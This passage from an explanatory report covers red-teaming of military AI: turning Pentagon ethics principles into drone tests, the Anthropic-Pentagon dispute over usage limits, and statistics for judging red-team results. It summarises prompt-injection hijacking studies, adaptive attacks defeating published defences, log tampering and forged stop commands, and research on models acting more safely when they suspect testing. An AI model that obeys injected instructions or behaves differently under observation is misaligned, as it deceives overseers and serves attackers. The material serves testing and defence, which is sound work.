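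The Pentagon had planned to include Anthropic's Claude, but Vincent reports that a contract dispute stopped this, so test results don't explain Claude's absence either. Anthropic wanted terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and use in connection with lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded access for any lawful purpose.

Tests before launch could cover only part of what users do with the portal. The medical pilot covered two defined uses, but people on GenAI.mil can ask about almost anything unclassified, and ChatGPT Mil lets them build custom versions for repeated jobs such as filling in travel forms. A custom version adds its own instructions and files to the model, so it may behave differently from what the department tested. When the portal opened, according to DefenseScoop, the Pentagon had not yet released comprehensive guides or formal training, which left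 many new users to work out for themselves when not to trust an answer.

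## Turning ethical principles into tests

The models on GenAI.mil hold clearances for the security of their cloud services, but these don't establish whether the models behave as the Pentagon's ethical principles require. The department adopted five principles for AI in February 2020, after an advisory panel, the Defense Innovation Board, spent 15 months developing them. Under these principles, AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, in combat and outside it. The Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020) defines each in one sentence and gives no measures. Before a red team can test a drone against the principles, somebody has to turn those definitions into claims that a test could show to be false.

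Turning ethical principles into tests became harder in January 2026, when the department changed what it meant by "responsible AI." A model that refuses to choose a target by itself can fail a test written for the new meaning even if it passes one written for the old.

### From principle to pass mark

A test needs a claim, an attack that might make the claim false, a measurement, and a pass mark chosen before anyone sees the results. The table gives one test for each principle. The tests are for the surveillance drone, except the one in the last row, which is for its armed version. The tests and pass marks are invented examples, not department policy.

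| Principle | Testable claim | Attack | Measurement | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible | The analyst checks every mark before passing it on | Flood the screen with false marks | Share of planted errors the analyst rejects | 90% |
| Equitable | The drone is about as accurate on every common type of civilian vehicle | Alter the look of one type | Gap between the highest and lowest error rates | 2 percentage points |
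| Traceable | An investigator can work out what produced each report | Edit or delete logs | Share of sampled reports explained correctly | 50 out of 50 |
| Reliable | The drone tells civilian from military vehicles | Paint, printed patterns, changed settings | Error rates for both kinds of vehicle | 1% of civilian vehicles wrongly reported, 85% of military ones found |
| Governable | Operators can stop an attack while their communications are under attack | Jam or delay the link | Time from the stop order until the drone turns away | 4 seconds |

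The governable principle can be turned into a test most directly, because it already calls for the ability to "disengage or deactivate" systems that show unintended behaviour. Testers can derive the pass mark from the weapon's timing. If an armed drone dives for 10 seconds and an operator typically needs 6 seconds to notice a wrong target and press stop, the command must arrive and the drone must turn away within the remaining 4 seconds.

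If the enemy jams the link, the stop command may never arrive. The designers could make the drone break off its attack whenever it loses contact for 2 seconds. It would pass the stopping test, but an enemy with a jammer could then call off every attack. The red team should also send false stop commands, because a drone that accepts commands from other people isn't under its operators' control.

The point at which testers start timing also matters, because the department's definition covers detecting unintended consequences as well as stopping them. If testers start timing when the operator presses the button, they will miss an attack that keeps the operator from noticing the wrong target.

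The "reliable" principle commits the department to testing safety, security and effectiveness, but only within "explicit, well-defined uses". The defined use therefore has to include enemy countermeasures, or a system could pass without being tested against them. The pass mark also has to count both the military vehicles a drone misses and the civilian vehicles it marks as military, since a drone that never marks anything as military would never make the second error.

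To test the traceable principle, the red team could change the detection threshold overnight and edit the log. An investigator who knows nothing about the attack would then have to explain why some trucks disappeared from the reports. The principle also calls for relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, so testers could show operators 40 video clips and ask them to predict which ones the vision model will get wrong. Operators who do no better than chance don't understand the drone well enough to know when to doubt it.

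The responsible and equitable principles are harder to test because they describe what people do. The department defines the equitable principle as taking "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias", and a programme could literally meet that definition by holding a training course. Testing the outcome, for example by comparing error rates between groups, is stricter and more useful. The medical pilot's search for demographic bias was a less systematic version of this comparison.

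For the responsible principle, testers can assess part of an analyst's care, which they can't measure directly, by planting errors and by measuring the workload. An analyst who must check 200 marks an hour has 18 seconds for each. If a red team triggers 400 more false marks in that hour, the analyst has only 6 seconds for each.

### When an attack reaches the reviewers too

A programme can test the model's reliability and the reviewers' judgment separately, but in use the two combine. Suppose a classifier labels 1% of civilian vehicles as military in normal conditions and 8% under attack. Human reviewers check every military label. They normally miss 10% of the errors, and they miss 30% when the red team also attacks their display, for example by blurring the video. The rate of errors that get past the reviewers is

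final error rate = classifier's error rate × share of errors the reviewers miss

In normal conditions this gives 1% × 10% = 0.1%. Under the combined attack it gives 8% × 30% = 2.4%, which is 24 times as high. The classifier's own error rate rises only eightfold, so anyone who looks only at its results will underestimate the increase by a factor of three.

Out of 10,000 civilian vehicles, these are the numbers that end up wrongly reported as military:

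| | Display intact | Display attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier not attacked | 10 | 30 |
| Classifier attacked | 80 | 240 |

With a pass mark of 1%, or 100 vehicles, the system passes if one team attacks only the classifier and another attacks only the display. It fails badly, with 240 errors, when a single enemy attacks both. Adding up the separate results doesn't reveal the problem, because the attack on the classifier adds 70 errors to the normal 10 and the attack on the display adds 20, for a total of only 100.

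The same arithmetic helps in choosing a fix. Halving the classifier's error rate under attack, to 4%, would leave 120 errors, while protecting the display so that reviewers again missed only 10% of the classifier's errors would leave 80. Protecting a display is probably also cheaper than making a vision model robust.

The multiplication assumes that reviewers miss the same share of errors whether or not an enemy caused them. That may be too optimistic. Paint that makes a van look military to the classifier might also fool a person, and reviewers who face eight times as many errors will get tired. A sudden increase in odd labels could also make reviewers suspicious, which would help them catch errors. Testers should therefore measure the reviewers' miss rate during the attack on the classifier instead of using the rate from normal conditions.

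An average can also hide which civilians bear the most risk. If pickup trucks make up a fifth of civilian traffic, the classifier's 8% could consist of 3% for other vehicles and 28% for pickups (0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 28%). Farmers who drive pickups would then run about nine times the risk of other drivers. A programme that reports only the average would miss this difference, which is a good reason to test the equitable principle separately.

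### What tests leave to lawyers and commanders

A red team can measure how often a drone mislabels vehicles, whether its logs survive tampering and how quickly it stops, but these measurements don't determine whether an attack is lawful. Under the law of war, a commander also has to judge proportionality. An attack is unlawful if the commander expects it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

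That judgment depends on the place and the moment. If 10 civilian vehicles a day use a road beside a military base, a final error rate of 2.4% means 0.24 wrongly reported vehicles a day, compared with 120 in a city with 5,000 vehicles a day. The military advantage depends on the battle, which no test of the drone includes. But the test results still matter to the commander, who must take feasible precautions to verify targets. Someone who knows that the reviewers' display is easy to attack has little excuse for relying on it without a second check.

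Logs can't establish who is answerable either. They may show that an analyst approved a wrong label after four seconds, but the blame might lie with the analyst, the commander who set the pace, a vendor who knew about the weakness, or the official who accepted the remaining risk. The "responsible" principle keeps department personnel responsible for the use of AI without specifying which ones.

In legal weapon reviews, lawyers see some of this evidence before a weapon reaches soldiers. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, requires member states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Britain has joined the treaty, while the United States has not but reviews weapons under its own policy. Under Directive 3000.09, senior US officials check that lawyers have completed a review of an autonomous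 weapon.

The lawyers consider whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a specific military target. For an AI weapon, the answer to the last question depends heavily on test results, because a lawyer can't tell from a classifier's weights how often it will confuse a van with a troop carrier. The lawyers need error rates for the conditions in which soldiers will use the weapon, including the enemy interference that can be expected there, and not just for a quiet test range.

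A review can also come with conditions. Lawyers might approve the armed drone for open country but advise against using it near civilian traffic until engineers have protected the display. Their approval covers only the weapon, so a commander still has to judge each attack. Their advice also goes out of date when the vendor retrains the classifier. The unarmed drone might not get a weapon review at all.

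### The new meaning of "responsible AI"

Secretary Hegseth signed a department-wide AI strategy memorandum on January 9, 2026 (Department of War, 2026). One paragraph clarifies "Responsible AI" under the slogan "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Models must not have ideological "tuning" that interferes with objectively truthful answers, or usage policies that may limit lawful military applications.

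Hegseth gave the department's AI office 90 days, until April 9, to set benchmarks for objectivity, which were to become a primary criterion in procurement. He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

The strategy neither mentions nor repeals the 2020 principles, but Hegseth ordered the AI office to bring existing AI guidance into line with his memorandum. Congress, however, wants the assessment framework under section 1533 to cover compliance with the department's ethical principles, so a programme may have to satisfy both the memorandum and the principles.

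A change to a system can often satisfy both standards. If engineers reduce the 28% error rate by adding pictures of pickups to the training data, the classifier becomes fairer and more truthful, so the change should be acceptable under either standard. The standards conflict if engineers can equalise the error rates only by making the classifier worse on other vehicles. A tester working from the equitable principle might accept that trade, while one working from the January strategy might call it tuning that interferes with the truth. An objectivity benchmark could in principle settle the matter, but a set of factual questions written for a chatbot couldn't test a vehicle classifier.

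Defenders of the new standard argue partly from the need for speed. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". The officials behind the 2020 principles also cared about competition. In its *DIB AI Principles supporting document*, the Defense Innovation Board called a competitive advantage in AI essential to national security. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said that the nation that successfully implements AI principles will lead in AI for many years. So both groups wanted an advantage in AI but disagreed about whether ethical limits help to secure it.

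The stronger argument for the new standard concerns democratic control. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that officials accountable to the president and the public must decide how to conduct a war. A vendor that can withhold or alter a critical technology, or attach conditions to it, creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. On this view, Congress and the courts set the limits on force, and a software licence shouldn't add others.

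Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) raises the objection that under an "any lawful use" clause, AI has to meet only the legal standard for force in general, not a higher standard of meaningful human control. But Hegseth didn't explicitly drop the department's stated preference for human control, so commanders may interpret it in different ways or ignore it. Defense One sees this as the kind of gap that the missing ethical principles were meant to fill.

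Two parts of the strategy are also in tension. If the law is to be the only limit on use, lawyers need good evidence of what a system does, yet Hegseth listed testing, evaluation and certification among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers". Removing pointless delays would do no harm, but skipping the simulated attack on the reviewers' display would leave a lawyer with an error rate of 0.8% when the rate under attack is 2.4%.

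### Anthropic's two limits

The contract dispute that kept Claude off GenAI.mil became the main test of the new standard. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic's terms for the department already allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department granted the company a top-secret facility clearance while those limits were in force. In autumn 2025, it demanded that Anthropic drop all restrictions. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions.

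Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different kind of reason for each limit. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. A red team could check that claim, at least for a particular weapon and mission. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. Measuring error rates cannot settle that argument, because it is about what the law should be.

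The department worried that Claude might be unavailable when commanders needed it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic had expected the department to call in real time for an exception to one of the company's limits. Commanders would understandably not want to do that during an operation. However, the California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policies.

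On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. On March 3, Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

On August 27, the district court in California ruled for Anthropic on the designation under one of the statutes, 10 U.S.C. § 3252. Congress wrote that statute to deal with adversaries who sabotage or subvert national security systems, and the court found no basis to believe Anthropic would do so. It also found that the government unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism.

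The most interesting part of the order for testers concerns a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned of backdoors, hidden biases and "drift". The court found it undisputed that a deployed Claude model doesn't change on its own and that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut it down. The department and cloud providers also test each new model before approving it, using prompts that resemble real work. The department's record contained no explanation of why those tests would fail to find drift or hidden biases.

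That criticism is fair for drift and for biases that show up in ordinary use, but weaker for backdoors, because testers can't try every possible trigger. That limit applies to every vendor's models, though, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI.

On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority held that the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act requires no hostile intent. It was enough that the department could reasonably fear a loss of life if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, treated training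 a model to refuse certain tasks as a way of manipulating how it works, though he accepted that Anthropic did so with "noble intentions". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, and Steptoe reports that she read the Act as requiring malicious intent.

The evidence of unreliability was thin by a tester's standards, because a finding about one version of a model is weak evidence about another, especially after the problem has been fixed. The appeals court's majority relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. According to the California court, that agency was using the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov, the version for national security work. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusals.

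The other main piece of evidence is also in dispute. Steptoe reports that, according to the government's evidence, Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms of use. But the California court found it undisputed that, before the designation, Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to its tools being used in that operation.

A test could have produced better evidence. The department could take 1,000 lawful tasks chosen by its own lawyers and analysts, give them to the exact version of Claude Gov it planned to use, and count the refusals. If the model refused 2 of them, a backup model might be enough, but if it refused 200, the department would have good reason to buy something else, whatever Anthropic's motives.

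However, such a test would detect only the model's own refusals. The California court described Anthropic's usage policy for the department as a purely contractual limit that the company had no technical means of enforcing. Claude Gov might therefore carry out a task that the contract forbids, which would show a red team that the limit depends on the department complying with the contract.

The limits that other companies agree with the department raise the same issue. Harris and Cho write in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by May 1, 2026, the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies in classified systems. OpenAI also made a deal. In a leaked memo that the California court summarised, Amodei dismissed its reported "safety layer" as "safety theater". He may or may not be right, but a red team can test a safety layer by attacking it.

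On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that they warned companies will hesitate to build in safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation. On November 18, the government opposed the request, Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) judged in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. No decision had appeared in news coverage by early December.

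### One refusal under two standards

Suppose the armed drone uses a language model to plan attacks. During a test, an operator tells the model to pick one of 12 vehicles and attack it without asking anyone to approve the choice. The model refuses and returns the decision to the operator. A tester has to record the refusal as a success or a failure.

Under the 2020 principles, a programme might have written the claim "the system never attacks a target that no person has approved", and a model that refused to help with such an attack would pass. Under the January 2026 standard, the tester would ask whether the use was lawful. Directive 3000.09 doesn't ban autonomous weapons, so if the weapon has passed its reviews and the attack is otherwise legal, the model fails for refusing lawful help.

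Not every refusal divides the standards in this way:

| What the model refuses to do | Test based on the 2020 principles | Test based on "any lawful use" |
|---|---|---|
| Attack an ambulance that is collecting the wounded | Pass | Pass, because the attack is unlawful |
| Attack a lawful target that no person has approved | Pass, if the programme requires human approval | Fail, if the limit comes from the vendor |
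| Summarise an intercepted message that describes violence | Fail, because this is part of its defined use | Fail |

The middle row depends on who set the limit. Hegseth objected to vendors' usage policies, and nothing in his paragraph on responsible AI stops the department from requiring human approval itself. If an Army programme office writes that limit into the drone's requirement, the same refusal becomes correct under both standards. The 2020 principles commit the department to judgment and care by its own personnel, and they don't give vendors a veto either.

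Before the exercise starts, testers should therefore get the department to decide which refusals it wants. Otherwise the red team and the vendor will argue about the score afterwards, and both can cite official policy.

An enemy may also try to cause refusals. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), Claude refused some requests that involved intercepted material describing violence. If a model at the ground station did the same, an enemy could stop it from summarising radio messages by adding gruesome passages to them. A red team can test this by sending the same messages with and without such passages and comparing the refusal rates.

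## What red-team numbers can and cannot prove

One successful attack proves that a weakness exists. If a red team hides a truck from the surveillance drone with printed film, an enemy could do the same. A search that finds no weakness proves much less, though testers can often estimate how much it does prove.

### What a clean record leaves open

Suppose the team attacks the drone n times and never succeeds. If each attempt independently has a probability p of success, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is

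p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

When none of n attack attempts succeeds, the upper limit on the true success rate at 95% confidence is about 3/n. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits this shortcut to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who formalised it in 1983.

| Attempts without a success | True success rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
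| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even a 1% success rate matters if the enemy can keep trying. In 100 independent tries, an attack that works 1% of the time has a 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. An army that has seen no successful attacks in 300 test runs could therefore still face one that would probably succeed within 100 tries.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, measured how much repeating an attack helped against an agent that used a 2024 version of Claude. Attackers used prompt injection to try to make it carry out five malicious tasks. On average, they succeeded 57% of the time with one try and 80% with 25. If every attack had a 57% chance each time, 25 tries would almost always have been enough, so some of the attacks must rarely work however often an enemy repeats them. Testers therefore need a success rate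 for each attack, because they can't correctly calculate the effect of repeated tries from an average.

When an attack takes several steps, the meaning of a clean record also depends on how much progress the attacker loses after a failure. Suppose an attacker needs four steps to change the drone's detection threshold, and each attempt at a step has a 10% chance of working. The chance of finishing within 100 attempts is below 1% if every failure sends the attacker back to the start, but about 99% if the attacker keeps each completed step.

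In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculated how much a record of failed attacks can prove. In their example, a team fails ten times at each of four steps and wants to show, with 97.5% confidence, that an attacker has at most a 1% chance of completing all four. The record supports that claim for an attacker who makes up to 169 attempts if a failure wipes out all progress, but only up to 10 if it wipes out none. An intruder who is thrown off one computer but keeps the passwords from three others is closer to the second case. The calculation assumes that an attacker who reaches a step in a real intrusion does no better there than a tester who started at that step, which the test can't check.

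A clean record can still be good evidence when failures would be common. A model that misbehaves on 1% of prompts has only about a 0.5% chance of producing no failures in 520 prompts, while one that misbehaves on 0.1% has a 59% chance. At the 1% rate, Kaur finds that a clean record even carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one observed failure. This is because a model with that rate would produce about five failures in 520 prompts, so seeing only one also suggests a lower rate. One failure is still enough to prove that the weakness exists.

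### Testing a fix

Suppose 12 of 60 attacks on the drone's vision model succeed before engineers retrain it, and 5 of 60 succeed afterwards. The success rate falls from 20% to 8.3%, a drop of 11.7 percentage points. An approximate 95% interval for the true drop is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

The square root is 6.3 points, so the interval runs from about −1 to 24 points. The retraining may have made a large difference or none, so the team hasn't yet shown that the fix works.

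If the true rates are 20% and 8.3%, the team would need about 140 attacks before the fix and 140 after it to have an 80% chance of showing an improvement. Lower rates require far more attacks. By the same standard, Kaur calculates that detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,670 prompts for each version.

The formula treats the two sets of attacks as unrelated. If the team used the same 60 attacks both times, it can compare the results attack by attack. Perhaps seven attacks stopped working after the fix and none started working. If the fix had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and all seven would go the same way only 1.6% of the time (2 × 0.5^7). That would be fairly good evidence that the fix works against those 60 attacks, but not that it would work against an attack an enemy designs after studying it.

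### Why the formulas are optimistic

Real attackers adapt. When CAISI and the UK's AISI developed attacks specifically for the 2024 Claude model, the success rate rose from 11% for the best existing attack to 81% for the best new one. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used tailored attacks to defeat 12 published defences for language models, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero.

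*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also found that defences that did well against fixed attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive ones. But the researchers ran the adaptive attacks on only 40 cases from a vulnerable subset, which may exaggerate the gap.

Some defences hold up against an attacker that adapts. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. The attacker eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself, but a filter that checked the model's answers with ordinary code leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

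The 3/n rule, which would put the filter's true leak rate below 0.02%, doesn't really apply because the attacker based each round on earlier ones. Kaur argues that an adaptive campaign is a single trial, however many attempts it contains. The filter's design is a better reason to trust it. The filter is ordinary code, so an attacker can't talk it out of applying a rule, though they might find a way to disguise the secret.

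Attempts can also be related when nobody adapts. Suppose the team's 60 clean runs against the drone used six paint designs, with ten runs each. Runs with the same design tend to turn out alike, so they provide less information than 60 unrelated runs. A standard correction is

effective number of runs = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of runs per design and ρ is the correlation between runs with the same design. If ρ is 0.1, the 60 runs provide about as much information as 32 independent runs, and the upper limit on the success rate rises from 4.9% to roughly 9%. If runs with the same design always gave the same result, the team would have six independent results, and the limit would be 39%.

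Testers also choose which attacks to try. A team that attacks only in daylight learns nothing about how often the drone fails at dusk, however many runs it makes. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries, and found that the prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This difference is expected because most users aren't attackers, and Kaur had no large collection of real attacks for comparison. But unless testers can show that their attacks resemble the enemy's, a test without failures can't establish an upper limit on how often the system will fail in the field.

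Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, so a test may make a model look safer than it is. *SayDo* (2026) found that three models controlling simulated robots acted unsafely less often when they suspected they were being tested, but it did not find that this suspicion systematically influenced outcomes.

### What a count of findings leaves out

The medical pilot's roughly 800 findings don't show how often problems occurred, because the total number of conversations is missing. If each finding came from a different conversation, the share of conversations that revealed a problem would be 40% if participants held 2,000 conversations and 1% if they held 80,000.

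A denominator can also mislead. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and readers can't tell how many of those were harmful. That missing figure is the one that matters to users, because they receive responses. Kaur found only one harm rate with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator in nine public disclosures from AI developers.

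Counts of findings also need severity grades. The 57% average in CAISI's experiment covered tasks as different as sending a harmless email and stealing a user's files for ransom. A programme could halve its count by fixing only the trivial findings.

Severity grades are useful only if different people would assign the same ones. Suppose two clinicians each review 100 findings and each call 10 of them serious. They agree on 84 of the 100, which sounds good. But they agree on only 2 of the 18 findings that at least one of them called serious. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

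kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two people each picked 10 of the 100 findings at random, they would agree on 82 of them on average (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). The observed agreement was 0.84, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.82)/0.18, or about 0.11, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The clinicians should work out what they mean by "serious" before anyone publishes a total.

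### Scores that can be compared

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that reach their stated goal. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that researchers often use the name for the share of goals reached at least once, however many attempts it took. They examined a study that reported 89% for a new method of jailbreaking a model and 31% for an older one. The new method's score came from 392 responses per goal and the older one's from a single response. With 392 tries, even an attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

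Repeating a plain request can work nearly as well as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent a model undisguised harmful requests, 50 times each, with its settings adjusted to make its answers highly random. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. In another study, the best of 17 sophisticated methods scored 88% on the same model, though the two studies used different judges.

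The judge, whether a person or a program, can also distort a comparison. In an example from the same paper, attacks truly succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge correctly assesses 80% of the answers from each. But it more often mistakes failed attacks for successes on one system, so the reported success rates are 46% and 60%.

False alarms can also inflate the success rate. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes an automated tool that reported many successful jailbreaks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. The researchers estimate that the simple scorers in most such tools catch about 90% of real successes and wrongly flag about 30% of harmless answers. If 5% of attacks worked, such a scorer would report a 33% success rate (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3).

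Lempinen and colleagues built a repeatable automated test with 25 jailbreak scenarios and used it on nine recent language models, all of which were vulnerable to some degree. The test's automated judge was 92% accurate, so on average it would misjudge 2 of the 25 scenarios. A difference of one or two successful attacks between models therefore means little. Even with a perfect judge and independent scenarios, a model that resisted all 25 attacks could have a true failure rate of up to 11%.

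Large competitions give more data. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes one in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 leading models. Every model was hijacked at least once, so knowing that a model could be hijacked would not have helped anyone choose between them. But the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models. In later tests, attacks that had worked on the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones, but not the reverse, which suggests that the differences were real. An army could use results like these to choose a language model for the drone's reports, provided the attackers had put similar effort into each model.

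### Discovery and validation

The problems with these numbers support the view that red-teaming is for discovery and can't validate anything. Chouldechova and colleagues note that red teams often look for an "existence proof", an example of bad behaviour that nobody had anticipated, without measuring how common it is. Majumdar and colleagues likewise see red-teaming as an exercise in critical thinking. A team that works this way moves on once it has learned from an attack, so there are few repeated runs to measure. Using the results as a pass mark also gives a programme a reason to hire a weak red team.

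Very rare harms are also hard to measure. Kaur considers testers who can run at most 100,000 prompts and want to tell whether a harm occurs at a given rate or at half that rate. If the higher rate is below about one in 70,000 prompts, even a test in which the harm never occurs can't double the odds in favour of the lower rate. For such harms, Kaur wants developers to rely on other kinds of evidence instead of ever larger tests.

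Kaur nevertheless thinks a test can support a claim no broader than the test itself. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) takes a similar approach to models that may recognise tests, and its audit produces a restricted claim instead of a capability score. For the drone, a restricted claim might be that a red team with the vision model's weights tried a new paint design on each of 300 daylight flights at one site and never hid a column. If the flights were independent, the success rate of such attacks under those conditions would be below 1% at 95% confidence.

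That claim doesn't cover night flights, intruders in the ground station or a later version of the model. For those, the army would need a wider assurance argument with other evidence, such as tests of a thermal camera and of the controls on who can change the detection threshold. It would also need to show that the failures the team measured affect how the drone performs its mission.

Owners can make a failed attack more informative by finding out how good the red team is. They could give the team a drone with a known weakness and see whether the team finds it. In a hypothetical example from Kaur, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If a system had even odds of being acceptable before the campaign, a failed attack raises them to 9 to 1. A campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of acceptable ones would raise them only to 3 to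 2, so a high success rate alone doesn't make a campaign's failures informative. Developers often build models with known faults for this kind of check, but according to Kaur almost none publish how often their red teams find the faults.

The bounded claim is more useful to an official who has to decide about the drone anyway. But it holds only if the team writes down the claim, the number of runs and the definition of success before the first flight. Otherwise, a team whose paint worked at dusk could report only the daylight flights, as if the paint had never worked.

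## From findings to decisions

When a red team finishes testing the surveillance drone, the drone's owners have a list of weaknesses and a target date for flying it. They have to decide how serious each weakness is, who will deal with it, whether the repair worked, and who will answer for whatever they leave unrepaired. These decisions are routine for ordinary software but harder for a trained model that nobody knows how to repair, especially if the vendor replaces the model every few months.

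### Grading, fixing and retesting

Suppose the team reports that it can break into the neglected computer at the ground station, that anyone with an account there can change the drone's detection threshold, and that paint lowers the vision model's confidence in a truck from 0.9 to 0.6.

A severity grade should start from the effect on the mission. In the earlier example, neither the paint nor a raised threshold hides a truck by itself, but together they let the whole column pass undetected. A programme that graded the two findings separately could call both minor and leave them for next year, so the combination needs its own grade and owner.

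| Finding | Owner | Repair or workaround | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected computer | Network staff | Update the software | Try the same way in, then look for others |
| Open access to the threshold | Programme office | Let two named people change it, and log each change | Try to change it from an ordinary account |
| Paint lowers confidence | Vendor | Retrain on painted trucks, which may help only partly | Try the old designs, then new ones made for the retrained model |
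| Paint and threshold together | Programme manager | Lock the threshold at its normal 0.5 | Repeat the combined attack in flight |

Locking the threshold takes little effort and makes this particular paint harmless without changing the model. An enemy with better paint could still push the score below 0.5.

Retests should again include runs without an attack. The filter in the earlier example lowered the drone's performance by 10 percentage points when nobody attacked and raised it by 10 when somebody did, so it improves performance overall only if the enemy attacks more than half of the missions.

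The Department of Defense requires a correction plan after a red-team event, but a plan doesn't guarantee a prompt repair. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) urges the Air Force to fix the most serious faults in the KC-46A tanker, as it did in its two previous reports.

Oversight can also end before retesting is finished. The services finished the main operational test of a new chemical-agent detector in August 2024, and the programme office then changed its software to improve detection and reduce false alarms. DOT&E stopped overseeing the detector in July 2025 because its development had stabilised, although the programme hadn't finished retesting the changes. The programme planned to test them with soldiers in the last three months of 2025, before a production decision in March 2026. The same could easily happen with a retrained vision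 model, leaving its developers as the main judges of whether the retraining worked.

### When nobody can repair the model

If retraining doesn't solve the paint problem, the army can restrict the drone's use, add human checks, monitor the drone more closely or withdraw it.

A restriction should address what the weakness makes unreliable. The drone's reports of trucks are still believable when paint is used, but a lack of reports is less reassuring. Suppose a column is in the valley on one day in five, and the drone never reports a column that isn't there. If the drone misses 10% of columns, a day without a report still leaves a 2.4% chance that one is present (0.02/0.82). If paint raises the miss rate to 45%, the chance is about 10% (0.09/0.89). The army could forbid commanders to treat a lack of reports as proof that a road is clear. This rule needs no new equipment, but people have to remember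 it when they are tired.

A second analyst would help somewhat. In the earlier exercise, the model and the analyst together missed the column in nine of 20 attacked runs. If a second analyst independently caught it in 40% of those nine, the army would miss it in about five. The real gain would probably be smaller, because both analysts would see the same paint in the same blurred video.

Monitoring reveals a problem only after it has done some damage. The army could compare the drone's reports with what ground patrols find later. If patrols confirmed ten columns and the drone had reported only five, the army would have good reason to investigate, since a drone that still caught 90% of columns would miss five or more out of ten only about 0.2% of the time, but five columns would already have passed unreported.

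Whether to withdraw the drone depends on what would replace it. If patrols alone would find 30% of columns, a drone that finds 55% under attack is still worth flying. The drone may compare worse if a printed pattern makes its model mark ambulances as military trucks, because patrols might rarely make that mistake. The army could then switch off the automatic marking and keep the camera.

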